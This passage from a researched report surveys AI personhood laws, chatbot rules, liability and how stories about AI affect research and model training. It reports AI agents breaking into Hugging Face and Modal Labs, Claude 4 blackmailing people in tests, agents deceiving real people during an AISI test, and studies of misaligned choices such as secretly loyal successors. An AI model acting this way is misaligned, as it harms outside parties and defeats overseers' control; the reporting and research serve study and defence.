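He proposes two remedies. A sunset clause would make a law lapse after, say, ten years unless legislators renewed it. A trigger clause would force a review if a body such as the National Academies, which advises the American government on science, found that understanding of AI's mental states had changed substantially. He also points to Britain, where a standing committee advises Parliament on animal sentience as the science develops. He worries that officials will treat the question as closed and neglect it, as they neglected research on gun violence after a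 1996 funding restriction.

This case is partly overstated. Legislators can repeal an ordinary law at any time, so none of these laws closes the question permanently. Rost's objection about unsettled science applies much better to Ohio and Missouri than to Idaho or Tennessee, because legislators can deny personhood without making any claim about consciousness. Under the most widely accepted legal theory, which Liebman calls orthodox, a person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties. That includes companies and ships, though nobody thinks ships have experiences.

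Still, a sunset clause would do little harm. If legislators forgot to renew the ban, the state would return to its earlier position, in which no law either granted or forbade AI personhood.

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, want governments to go further in keeping legal power with humans. They distinguish two kinds of legal personhood. Natural personhood belongs to humans because of what they are. Juristic personhood is a practical arrangement that lets a company sign contracts, own property and go to court.

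On natural personhood, their argument has three steps.

1. Humans deserve rights because each is a lasting subject of experiences, some good and some bad.
2. Current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, given their architecture.
3. Even if they were conscious, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness. A frontier AI system works more like a swarm than like one continuous individual, so it is unclear who would hold the rights.

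The third step is the most useful because it doesn't depend on settling whether machines are conscious. It counts against giving an AI the rights of a human individual, but a swarm that could suffer might still deserve some protection from cruelty. Legislators could provide that without making it a person, as they do for animals.

*Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel, 2026), a summary published on 2 December, presents a slippery-slope argument about juristic personhood. Its main example is a company run entirely by AI, an idea under discussion in Delaware. American companies can already spend money to influence elections, so an AI that controlled one could do the same. Hoel expects AI systems to use any rights they gain to argue for more. If they ever got the vote, they could outnumber humans by copying themselves.

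The point about companies is strong, because those rights already exist and an AI would not have to win them. The point about voting is much weaker, because companies have had legal rights for centuries without getting a vote, and a Delaware company run by AI would not get one either. Hoel replies that AI can plead its own case and is easier to see as human than a company is. That may be true, but most people in Caviola's experiments were unmoved when a chatbot begged for mercy.

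Argentina has moved in the opposite direction. In June 2026 President Javier Milei announced a draft law to create "non-human corporations", which AI agents could own and run with no human shareholders. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that there would be nobody to hold responsible, since prison means nothing to a machine. Milei replied that legal status would make AI agents easier to control, because the authorities could fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them. He added, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), that this would not bring on the "Judgment Day of Terminator". A politician can evidently use the rogue-machine story to mock opponents of AI rights as well as to frighten supporters.

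In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that giving AI rights need not mean losing control of it. American law, they argue, already balances one person's rights against another's safety. Even if a future AI had a right to continue existing, the law could allow an off-switch that suspends the system and stores its state, because the suspension could be reversed. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. They address the fear that nobody could legally stop a dangerous AI, but not Hoel's worry about money and elections.

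Rost and Hoel disagree less than their titles suggest. Hoel thinks it wrong to rule out AI personhood merely because a machine is made of silicon, and Rost doesn't ask any state to grant it now. A ban on AI personhood with a review date would fit both positions. It could be combined with Hoel and Aguirre's other recommendations, including human control over AI systems, registration, and decisions that a court can read. They also recommend designing AI to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible, but nobody can verify that without an agreed theory of consciousness, which science lacks.

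### What a chatbot may claim

New York's law instead restricts what a chatbot may tell children about itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. According to Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026), operators must check users' ages, and a companion chatbot may not suggest to anyone under 18 that it "is human, alive, or experiences human emotions". It also may not claim a personal relationship with the child or present its output as a personal opinion. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Boston 25 News reports that the state's attorney general will be able to sue for damages, have a chatbot shut down and have data destroyed.

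New York's approach avoids the main fault of Ohio's bill. Legislators had to decide whether a company may let its product persuade a child that it has feelings, but not whether a machine can feel. A chatbot's claims about its feelings are poor evidence of whether it has any, and a child would have difficulty recognizing that.

The law's wording is hard to apply. Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot whether it is conscious, and it answers that scientists disagree about whether AI could be. That answer is accurate, but it might leave the child thinking that the chatbot could be alive. A flat denial would be safer for the company but less accurate. Tech:NYC, an industry group, criticised the law's "vague language", and Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, asked where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

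This law best matches reports of children harmed by companion chatbots, rather than stories about aware machines. Hochul signed it during her re-election campaign, amid growing warnings about existential risk, but she talked about chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends". The law's other bans, on flattery, sexual material and encouraging secrecy, are about manipulation. Earlier in the month she signed it, eight states had sued OpenAI over alleged harm to children.

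Earlier laws and federal policy also pushed New York this way. California's rules on companion chatbots had been in force since January, and Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon all restricted chatbots in 2026. In December 2025 President Trump had signed an order threatening to challenge state AI laws in court and withhold some funding, but the White House exempted laws that protect children. So a legislator who wanted to regulate AI without conflict with the president had a good reason to choose child safety, whatever was in the news.

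Tennessee has a narrower law of the same kind, which since July 2026 has barred companies from advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, according to Orrick. As with New York's law, officials can enforce it without a theory of consciousness, because they only need to look at what the company claimed.

### Who takes the blame for an autonomous machine

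Several sponsors feared that companies would blame their AI for accidents. Their bills are mostly a precaution for now, since no state treats AI as a person. Michael Froomkin, a law professor quoted by SAN, thinks other unresolved questions matter more, such as whether the law treats a chatbot as a product or a service. That classification affects how easily someone harmed by a chatbot can sue.

California's solution is more direct. Under a law in effect since 1 January 2026, a company or person who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the National Law Review. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI under this law, OpenAI could not avoid liability by saying its agents had acted on their own. It could still dispute other parts of the case, such as how much damage the agents did.

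A headline about a "rogue AI" that disobeyed its makers may leave readers thinking that the makers are less to blame, as Corion's boss blamed his assistant. Under the rule, that excuse doesn't work in a Californian court. The rule also shows that the liability argument for personhood laws is incomplete, because a state can stop companies from blaming their software without taking a position on whether software is sentient.

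### Responses to rogue AI

Illinois passed a law on advanced AI in 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, so the law cannot have been a response to it, though it looks like one. Senate Bill 315 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to have plans for preventing catastrophes, including large-scale hacking, and to let an independent auditor check that they follow those plans. The bill was already awaiting Governor JB Pritzker's signature in June, and he signed it on 6 July. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following week, and the attack was disclosed on 16 July.

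Earlier warnings about catastrophe could still have influenced the Illinois bill. But the bill borrowed from laws that California and New York passed in 2025, so checking for copied text leads back to those states. Illinois legislators added the auditor provision, which is the part most likely to reflect their own concerns.

Connecticut's law could cause similar confusion. Its protections for employees of large AI developers who report dangers took effect on 1 October 2026, during heavy news coverage of rogue AI, but the governor had signed them in May. The date of the decision matters more for judging causes than the date a law takes effect.

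The federal responses came later, and only some have a clear link to the break-in. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September into OpenAI's part in it, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). This is the best example of a rogue-AI event causing an official response, because the inquiry followed the event, named it and had no obvious precedent.

The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers is a weaker case. An official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September, but Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The disclosure therefore can't have prompted the investigation, though it may have affected what investigators asked.

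President Trump rejected guardrails, writing in mid-September that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord followed weeks of public warnings from the industry, which are a likelier immediate cause than the July break-in alone. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so the outside audits are optional. Illinois had made such audits compulsory before the break-in.

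Public alarm also failed to produce binding rules in states where politicians wanted them. Florida's Senate passed Governor Ron DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights" in its regular session, but the House didn't take it up, so he put it on the agenda of a special session in April. In June, High Plains Public Radio still counted Florida among the states that had held back. Federal pressure, crowded calendars and disagreements between chambers can stop a popular bill. Another reason is that most Americans favour safety rules in polls, but few rank AI among their most important issues.

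It is too early to conclude that the break-in had no effect on the law. Many state legislatures do most of their work in the first half of the year and had finished by July, so legislators have had little chance to respond. Their 2027 sessions will be a better test. A bill that names the Hugging Face attack, or requires developers to isolate AI agents securely during tests, would be hard to explain without the attack, but legislators who had never heard of it could still propose a bill that only repeats the Illinois audit rule.

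## Effects on research priorities and on the models' training text

Stories about AI can attract money and people to a research project before it has results, and they become part of the text from which new models learn. The evidence for the effect on money and people is mostly recollections and timing that suggests a link. The effect on models is easier to test, and experiments show that text about AI can change how a small model responds to ethical dilemmas. But text that developers added on purpose had a larger effect than the AI stories already on the internet, and later training can override it.

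### How promises and warnings attract money

In the sociology of expectations, researchers such as Harro van Lente and Nik Brown study how statements about the future change what people do in the present. A new technology has no customers or results at first, so its supporters have to promise some. If funders believe the promise, they pay for the work and expect researchers to deliver what was promised. Rivals may then join in for fear of falling behind, even if they doubt the promise.

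An expectation can help make itself true. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling at a regular rate, and chip makers later planned their research to meet that timetable. Expectations can also collapse, as they did in the "AI winters" of the 1970s and 1980s, when disappointed funders withdrew their support.

Warnings can attract money too, because a technology that could destroy humanity must also be very powerful. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the development of human-level AI. Altman said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

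*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) uses this case to show how a warning can backfire. Someone says that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate it, but investors remember only that it is coming. Altman co-founded OpenAI, so his account of that decision deserves some weight. But it is one person's recollection in a social media post, and he may have enjoyed crediting an opponent.

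### How AI professionals describe their work

Anthis and his colleagues studied how people make sense of AI more generally. They collected 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. Software grouped words that appear in similar contexts into topics, such as "killer robots" and "labor costs". The researchers discussed these topics with AI professionals in 57 interviews, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

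They found three main debates:

- **Method.** Some people favour systems built on experts' rules and an understanding of cause and effect, and others favour systems that learn from ever more data. One critic complained that colleagues simply wanted to "throw more AI" at a problem.
- **Mind.** AI can seem like a tool or more like a coworker. One participant dismissed the coworker idea as a "marketing ploy", while another thought a chatbot deserved the status of an "early proto-entity".
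- **Morality.** Some people want to slow AI development down and others want to speed it up. Participants who discussed moral questions usually stressed either the benefits or the risks, and seldom both.

These frames could plausibly affect research. Someone who sees AI as only a tool has little reason to fund a study of its welfare. Anthis and colleagues also suggest that the idea of abilities emerging unpredictably from larger models may both frighten the public and excite investors. However, they did not measure whether any frame changed what companies or funders did. They recruited participants through LinkedIn events, and only 16% described themselves as researchers, so the interviews are better evidence of how people in the industry talk than of how anyone sets a research agenda.

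### Which changes in research came from stories?

The clearest case of public narratives shaping research is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether text about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, makes new models behave worse. Tice, Radmard and colleagues write that their paper would not exist without essays by Alex Turner, Joe Carlsmith and two pseudonymous writers. They also had a model write their test questions from published texts about AI risk, including *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the near future. But the essays that prompted the study were detailed arguments about AI, so the case is weak evidence that films or newspapers influence research.

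Public belief that AI is conscious can also become a reason for research. Comșa calls for a change in priorities, with more research on why people hold this belief and what follows from it. She cites research suggesting, for example, that a chatbot may more easily manipulate people who see a mind in it.

Other new research has a more direct explanation than public narratives. When Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025, it cited a report on possible AI consciousness whose contributors included the philosopher David Chalmers. Developers measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, because it undermines their safety tests. They would have needed to do so even without press coverage.

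*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the blackmail problem surfaced when Anthropic assessed Claude 4 during training, and that the company decided to improve its safety training as a result. Anthropic therefore knew about the problem before the headlines appeared, although they may have made it more urgent.

The influence of public narratives on government funding is less clear. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* warning of a race to build "God-like AI". Later that month the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce to help the country build and adopt safe AI models. In June it chose Hogarth to lead the taskforce, which by November had become the AI Safety Institute. His warning may have helped him get the job and may have influenced how he did it. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, so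 officials also had an impressive new system to respond to.

Counting publications would not show whether news coverage leads to more research on AI awareness. A chatbot that talks fluently about its feelings can prompt both news stories and research papers, so the two would rise together even if neither influenced the other. A better test would be whether publications increase after a film about AI awareness attracts a large audience when there is no new technical result.

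### Does work on extinction take money from present harms?

In *Wired* in 2022, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru criticised wealthy supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, for steering AI research towards speculative dangers. Hoes and Gilardi tested a different claim and found that headlines about extinction did not distract readers from present harms. Their finding does not show whether money was diverted, or how much.

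To show that extinction research takes money from work on present harms, critics would need to know how much each received before and after the warnings, and what funders would have supported without them. Shares of funding alone can mislead. If funding for work on present harms rises from £90 million to £110 million while funding for extinction research rises from £10 million to £40 million, the share for present harms falls from 90% to 73%, even though that work receives £20 million more.

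Critics of the diversion claim can answer that a donor who gives money to prevent extinction might never have funded research on biased algorithms, in which case some of that money would be new to the field. This argument is weaker for public research budgets, where one programme may directly replace another.

Some research helps with both kinds of harm. The test questions that Tice and colleagues used cover sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to flatter its user, as well as attempts to gain power. But the overlap is incomplete, because their training documents concerned loss of control, while the standard safety data they used later mostly concerned toxic language and requests for dangerous help. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI became slightly worse after the later training, which they attribute to this mismatch. A developer can't assume that money spent on one kind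 of safety will also improve the other.

### Could a law discourage consciousness research?

Tony Rost has the opposite worry, that laws denying AI consciousness will discourage research on it. In The Regulatory Review, he compares them to the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using certain funds to "advocate or promote gun control". The amendment did not ban research on gun violence, but Rost reports that funding for such research fell by 96% and stayed low for 24 years. He thinks institutions understood what legislators wanted and acted on it without any enforcement.

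The comparison with the Dickey Amendment is weaker than it looks because, as Rost acknowledges, the AI laws do not restrict research funding. The Dickey Amendment applied to the agency that paid for much of the research on guns. Congress also redirected $2.6 million of the agency's budget, the amount it had been spending on gun injuries, to research on brain injuries, so the fall in funding was not just a reaction to a signal. A state law on AI personhood does not similarly instruct a federal agency or a private laboratory.

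Research has also continued since the first of these laws. In April 2026 Anthropic published a study of emotion-like representations inside its model. The company said these representations influence the model's behaviour but do not show that the model feels anything. The study doesn't settle whether the laws discourage research, because a private company in California has little reason to fear a law in Idaho. A state university that depends on legislators for money might be more cautious. Researchers could compare grant applications on AI consciousness from universities in Utah and similar states before and after Utah's law of 2024, though there may be too few applications.

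Ridicule may be the more realistic danger. Comșa notes that the neuroscience of consciousness began to develop once it became an acceptable subject for scientists, around 1990. If that acceptance helped the field grow, ridicule could hold back research on machine consciousness. But public interest in talking chatbots could make the subject easier to fund.

### When researchers give the warnings

AI researchers also create public narratives. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives signed it too. The letter urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing'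 of development* (MLex, 2026). It did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

The letter came just after a real event, OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its agents had carried out the Hugging Face break-in and hacked another company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He also said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare. The break-in probably brought the letter more attention and perhaps more signatures, but the letter may well have been in preparation already, since gathering support across rival companies usually takes longer than a week.

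Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar case on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Critics often call such warnings marketing. A company that says its product could threaten civilisation is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily capable. Rules on the pace of development could also suit companies that are already ahead. Anthis and colleagues point out that people can readily dismiss any claim about powerful AI as a "marketing ploy", and that scandals such as the one at Theranos, which exaggerated what its blood tests could do, make this dismissal more convincing.

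The best reply is that some of these companies accepted setbacks and risks. Altman said the break-in forced OpenAI to pause model training, and outside evaluators may find problems that a company would rather hide. Employees who sign a letter about slowing down may also risk the value of their own shares. The letter is harder to interpret, because thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Their support made the request more credible to its admirers, but it also made signing less risky for employees.

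The motive behind a warning is a poor guide to whether it is true, because a self-interested warning can be accurate. Whether the danger is real has to be judged on the technical evidence. A sincere warning can also work as an advertisement for the technology. Yudkowsky wanted to stop the development of superintelligence, but by Altman's account he helped it along.

### Do stories about bad AI make models behave badly?

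Public warnings also end up on the internet, where developers collect text to train new models. A language model learns to predict text, so if most of the AI systems described in its training text lie or resist shutdown, it might predict that an AI assistant does the same and then behave that way. Turner calls this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice and colleagues tested the idea by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Leading commercial models are far larger. Each version was trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The first was trained on ordinary internet text. For the second, the researchers removed documents about AI and unfriendly non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For the other two, they added invented documents, such as news articles, research papers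 and science fiction, to the ordinary text. These made up about 1% of the training text and described AI behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

The models then answered 4,174 questions, each describing a dilemma and offering one aligned and one misaligned choice. In one question, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles, and the invented documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

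| Training text | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook questions are the fairer test because the models had not been trained on thousands of documents about the same situations. On those questions, adding negative stories about AI made no difference, while adding positive ones nearly eliminated misaligned answers. Removing text about AI also helped, but the filter removed neutral and favourable text along with the frightening stories, so this result can't show that the frightening stories caused the misaligned answers.

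The ordinary model's 45% is also less alarming than it sounds, because random guessing between two choices per question would produce 50%. The model may have had only a weak tendency either way, and good stories gave it a strong one.

Part of the effect survived further training as a chat assistant. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model gave misaligned answers 34% of the time and the model trained on good stories 9%. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad stories also did better than the ordinary one after this training. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has already been exposed to it. However, when they added the bad stories only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm persisted.

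The researchers had the resources to train each version only once, so they could not measure how much results vary by chance between runs. The models also only chose between written answers and never had to act. A model that picks the right answer might still break into a server when it has the tools to do so.

### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

Kutasov and his colleagues studied Claude 4, a much more capable model, and concluded that it blackmailed people in tests mainly because its safety training had gaps. That training was almost entirely chat, whereas the blackmail test gave Claude tools and a job to do. They think that in this unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on what it had learned from the internet, "most likely" from science fiction. This explanation fits the results of a related test, in which the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a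 name other than Claude.

Anthropic then trained a model on fictional stories about admirable AI and on documents about Claude's constitution, its written account of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that stories caused the problem, since a remedy can work without reversing the cause. Training on conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas also worked, cutting misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1%. To test the cause directly, Anthropic would have to train a model without the science fiction.

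Public accounts of the study were simpler and more confident. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company tracing the behaviour primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) left out the gaps in safety training. In October Silicon Canals, a technology news site, corrected an article that had presented science fiction as a proven cause.

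### How later training can override the stories

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how firmly such lessons hold in models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI chooses crews for trading ships. They trained one version of the model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both versions on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice.

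When the two goals later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the practice stage but changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour profit over the charter. After that, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still endorsed the charter when asked about it. A similar change also cut the profit model's profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%.

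The documents also worked poorly for rules that the model never practised. Documents about two such rules raised compliance from 19% to 53%, so the model still broke them almost half the time. Baines and colleagues conclude that public evidence does not justify relying on this method to align powerful AI. Their training process was simpler than those used by leading companies, and those companies may get better results.

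These findings count against both the strongest fears about science fiction and the strongest hopes for improving AI with good stories. If a few hundred examples can override millions of words about fairness, they might also override millions about killer robots. Developers also choose what to add, and Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of good stories by adding them only in the last tenth of initial training. Also filtering out other text about AI helped little more, so their results give novelists and safety researchers no strong reason to stop writing about dangerous AI.

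*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a warning from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, that text about superhuman AI seems far more negative than text about today's assistants. A future model that came to see itself as superhuman might draw on the more negative text. Researchers can't fully test this on present models, but they could tell a model that it is superhuman and check whether its answers get worse.

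## How to report and explain AI awareness responsibly

There is plenty of advice on writing about AI for the public, most of it based on professional judgement or ethics. The main exception comes from the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to talk about social issues. It tested its wording on the public, but mainly to explain bias in AI, not self-aware or rogue machines. Advisers disagree about whether writers should describe software as acting and whether they should state flatly that it isn't conscious.

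### What the guidance recommends

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, publishes a stylebook that journalists at many other outlets follow. In *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, Meir announced that AP asks journalists not to give AI systems human characteristics or gendered pronouns. The reason given in AP Stylebook's *AI* is that these systems have no thoughts or feelings but can respond as if they did. The same entries describe AI systems as "not conscious", without qualification.

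Garance Burke, the journalist behind the guidance, told the Reuters Institute that AP had consulted experts inside and outside the agency and circulated the text for comment. Consulting this way is a sensible way to write a style rule, but it doesn't show how the rule affects readers.

AP expanded its AI chapter in May 2026, so some of the earlier wording may have changed. Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, reports a new entry on AI agents, which AP describes as systems designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution. AP evidently accepts that software can act. This fits its older rule, because "the agent sent a message" describes an action without implying that the software has a mind, unlike "the agent felt trapped".

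The Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law is stricter. Its director, Tucker (2022), in *Artifice and Intelligence*, announced that the centre would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" altogether. She thinks they make ordinary data-processing products sound mysterious and glamorous, which suits the companies that sell them. Her centre follows four principles instead:

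1. Be as specific as possible about what a technology is and how it works.
2. Point out what companies or governments have kept secret. If an employer buys software advertised as reading workers' emotions, and the seller calls its method a trade secret, the article should include both facts.
3. Name the companies that created and spread the product.
4. Attribute agency to the people who build and use the technology, never to the technology. Tucker suggests "machine training" as a substitute for "machine learning", because training sounds like something a person does with a machine.

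FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data. It advises writers to then add that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are", and to describe the people involved at every stage of its development. Its other recommendations are about presenting AI as a matter of bias, power and justice.

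The fourth source, *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025), concerns consciousness directly and proposes rules for organisations that do advanced AI research. Under its rule on communication, organisations should not make overconfident or misleading statements about their ability to understand or create conscious AI. This covers denials as well as boasts, so a company shouldn't promise investors a conscious machine or make its chatbot insist that it could not possibly be conscious because it is an AI. Lappas works for Conscium, a company with an interest in the subject, but the argument for honesty doesn't depend on that affiliation.

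These recommendations have different kinds of support. Researchers tested some by showing people the wording and measuring its effect. Others are inferred from research on a related question. A third group rests on ethics and would be worth following even if it had no effect on anyone's opinion.

| Recommendation | Source | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Don't give AI human traits or gendered pronouns | AP | Inferred: people who read that a machine has feelings see more of a mind in it |
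| Explain specifically what the technology does | Tucker | Ethics |
| Point out what companies keep secret | Tucker | Ethics |
| Name the company responsible | Tucker | Ethics |
| Attribute agency only to people | Tucker | Ethics, with a test of a related message |
| Define AI as a process that finds patterns in data | FrameWorks | Tested, but weakly |
| Add that it isn't aware or conscious like humans | FrameWorks | Tested, but weakly |
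| Describe the people involved at every stage | FrameWorks | Tested against a control group |
| Avoid overconfident claims and denials about consciousness | Butlin and Lappas | Ethics |

### How good the tests were

The value of a "tested" label depends on the quality of the test. In a pilot study, 250 people rated nine statements about AI, read one of five definitions and rated the statements again. The FrameWorks Institute reports in its methods supplement that two of the definitions worked best at reducing people's focus on AI as sentient or conscious. One of them included the sentence about AI lacking human awareness, but the other, the plainest of the five, didn't mention consciousness.

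If that result is right, a writer can weaken readers' belief that a machine has a mind just by explaining what the machine does. But only about 50 people read each definition, and there was no control group that read none. Some answers may have changed because people were answering for the second time. Only 21% of participants said their understanding of AI had changed.

FrameWorks then ran three larger randomized experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, using a control group that read nothing. Two messages about the people who build, test and use AI lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans, by about 4% and 6%, though one change met only a looser standard of statistical significance. The surveys also asked whether AI can develop a consciousness, but the results FrameWorks published to support its advice are about bias and human involvement, so they don't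 show whether denying that AI is conscious changes people's belief that it can become so.

In the focus groups, some participants who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might take over seemed reassured when they heard that it has no consciousness. FrameWorks counts this as a success. But in the Corion experiments, people who read about a sentient machine assumed that it was autonomous too, so telling people that a machine isn't conscious may make them think it can't act on its own. That would be false reassurance, because a program can go beyond its instructions and do harm whether or not it feels anything.

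The recommended definition is out of date for the same reason. FrameWorks admits that the definition leaves out technical detail, but "a process that finds patterns in data" tells readers little about a system that works through a long task on the open internet. The phrase "isn't aware" is also ambiguous. Many models can recognise when they are being tested, which is awareness in the functional sense, so "there is no good evidence that it has experiences" would be safer.

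A message can also work well and still be wrong. In one example about health insurance, FrameWorks says that software labels patients with low past spending as high risk, which denies them extra care. This reverses the best-known real case, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described in *Science* in 2019. The software in that case gave Black patients lower risk scores because health systems had spent less on them, and patients needed a high score to get extra help. Testing the message on the public would not reveal the mistake.

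### Can software do things?

Of Tucker's principles, the fourth has the most influence on stories about rogue AI and is the most disputed. In *The Inward Turn*, the librarian Davis considers it the crucial one. He asks who is responsible if an AI tool "made a mistake", and worries that such phrases hide the company.

Davis applies the principle to a Google document that describes AI as a conversation partner. In his version, Google built the interface to imitate conversation, encouraging users to hand over more data and stay longer. This makes Google the subject of the sentence, but it also adds an unsupported claim about the product's purpose. Writers who insist on a human subject for every verb may end up guessing at people's motives.

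The case against the principle is that it can hide the most important fact about an incident, that nobody told the software to do what it did. *Incident Report* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes AI agents that tried to deceive real people during a cybersecurity test in July, though the institute never instructed them to deceive anyone. A report that mentioned only human decisions would leave readers thinking that somebody at the institute had ordered the deception.

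Two published accounts of that incident show what each approach gains and loses. In *Incident Report*, the programmer Willison (2026) made AISI the subject, writing that it had "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with their safety filters off. Readers know at once who was responsible. But "accidentally" might suggest an employee typed the wrong address, when the surprising part was how the software pursued its task. Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* makes that part clear. The weakness of its headline is the word "unprompted", because AISI had prompted the agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge, though not in this way.

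The dispute is easier to resolve if we separate action from responsibility. If a dog bites a postman, its owner may have to pay. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the law. It starts from the fact that AI systems act with a high degree of independence but are not legal persons, and proposes a legal fiction for tracing who is culpable. California's rule that companies can't escape liability by blaming an autonomous AI doesn't require denying that the AI acted either.

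Tucker's worry is still justified when an article describes only what the software did. Writers can address it by saying what people did in the same sentence or the next one. For example, an article could say that the agent contacted people outside the test and that the institute had given it access to the internet. Naming the company and explaining the set-up, as her other principles require, is most of what is needed to keep people accountable.

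The verbs "tried" and "deceived" remain difficult because they could describe either behaviour alone, as "sent" and "copied" do, or a mind, as "hated" does. They are reasonable when they describe what the behaviour was directed at, as long as the article doesn't add a feeling or a grudge. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers the term "genie behavior". It suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher never intended, which fits the AISI case better than rebellion does. However, a genie also has a mind of its own, and Schneier's title still uses "going rogue".

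### Three ways to talk about consciousness

One option is to deny plainly that AI is conscious and to avoid building systems that seem to be. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, argued for this in an August 2025 essay. He was less worried about conscious machines than about people who believe in them, grow attached to them and campaign for their rights. Pope Leo XIV took the denial further in 2026. *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, by Will, Mitch and colleagues, reports that his encyclical says AI systems do not undergo experiences or feel joy or pain.

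Supporters of plain denial got a good example that year when the biologist Richard Dawkins, after three days of conversation with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, told it that it was conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth replied that Dawkins was very likely wrong and had mistaken his own amazement for an argument. If fluent conversation can impress a famous scientist this much, a lonely teenager will find it harder to resist.

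*A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) adds that believing in machine consciousness too early could be dangerous, because if a chatbot that encouraged self-harm had protected status, stopping it might become legally and ethically difficult. This seems exaggerated, since the law restrains dangerous people and dogs without denying that they are conscious.

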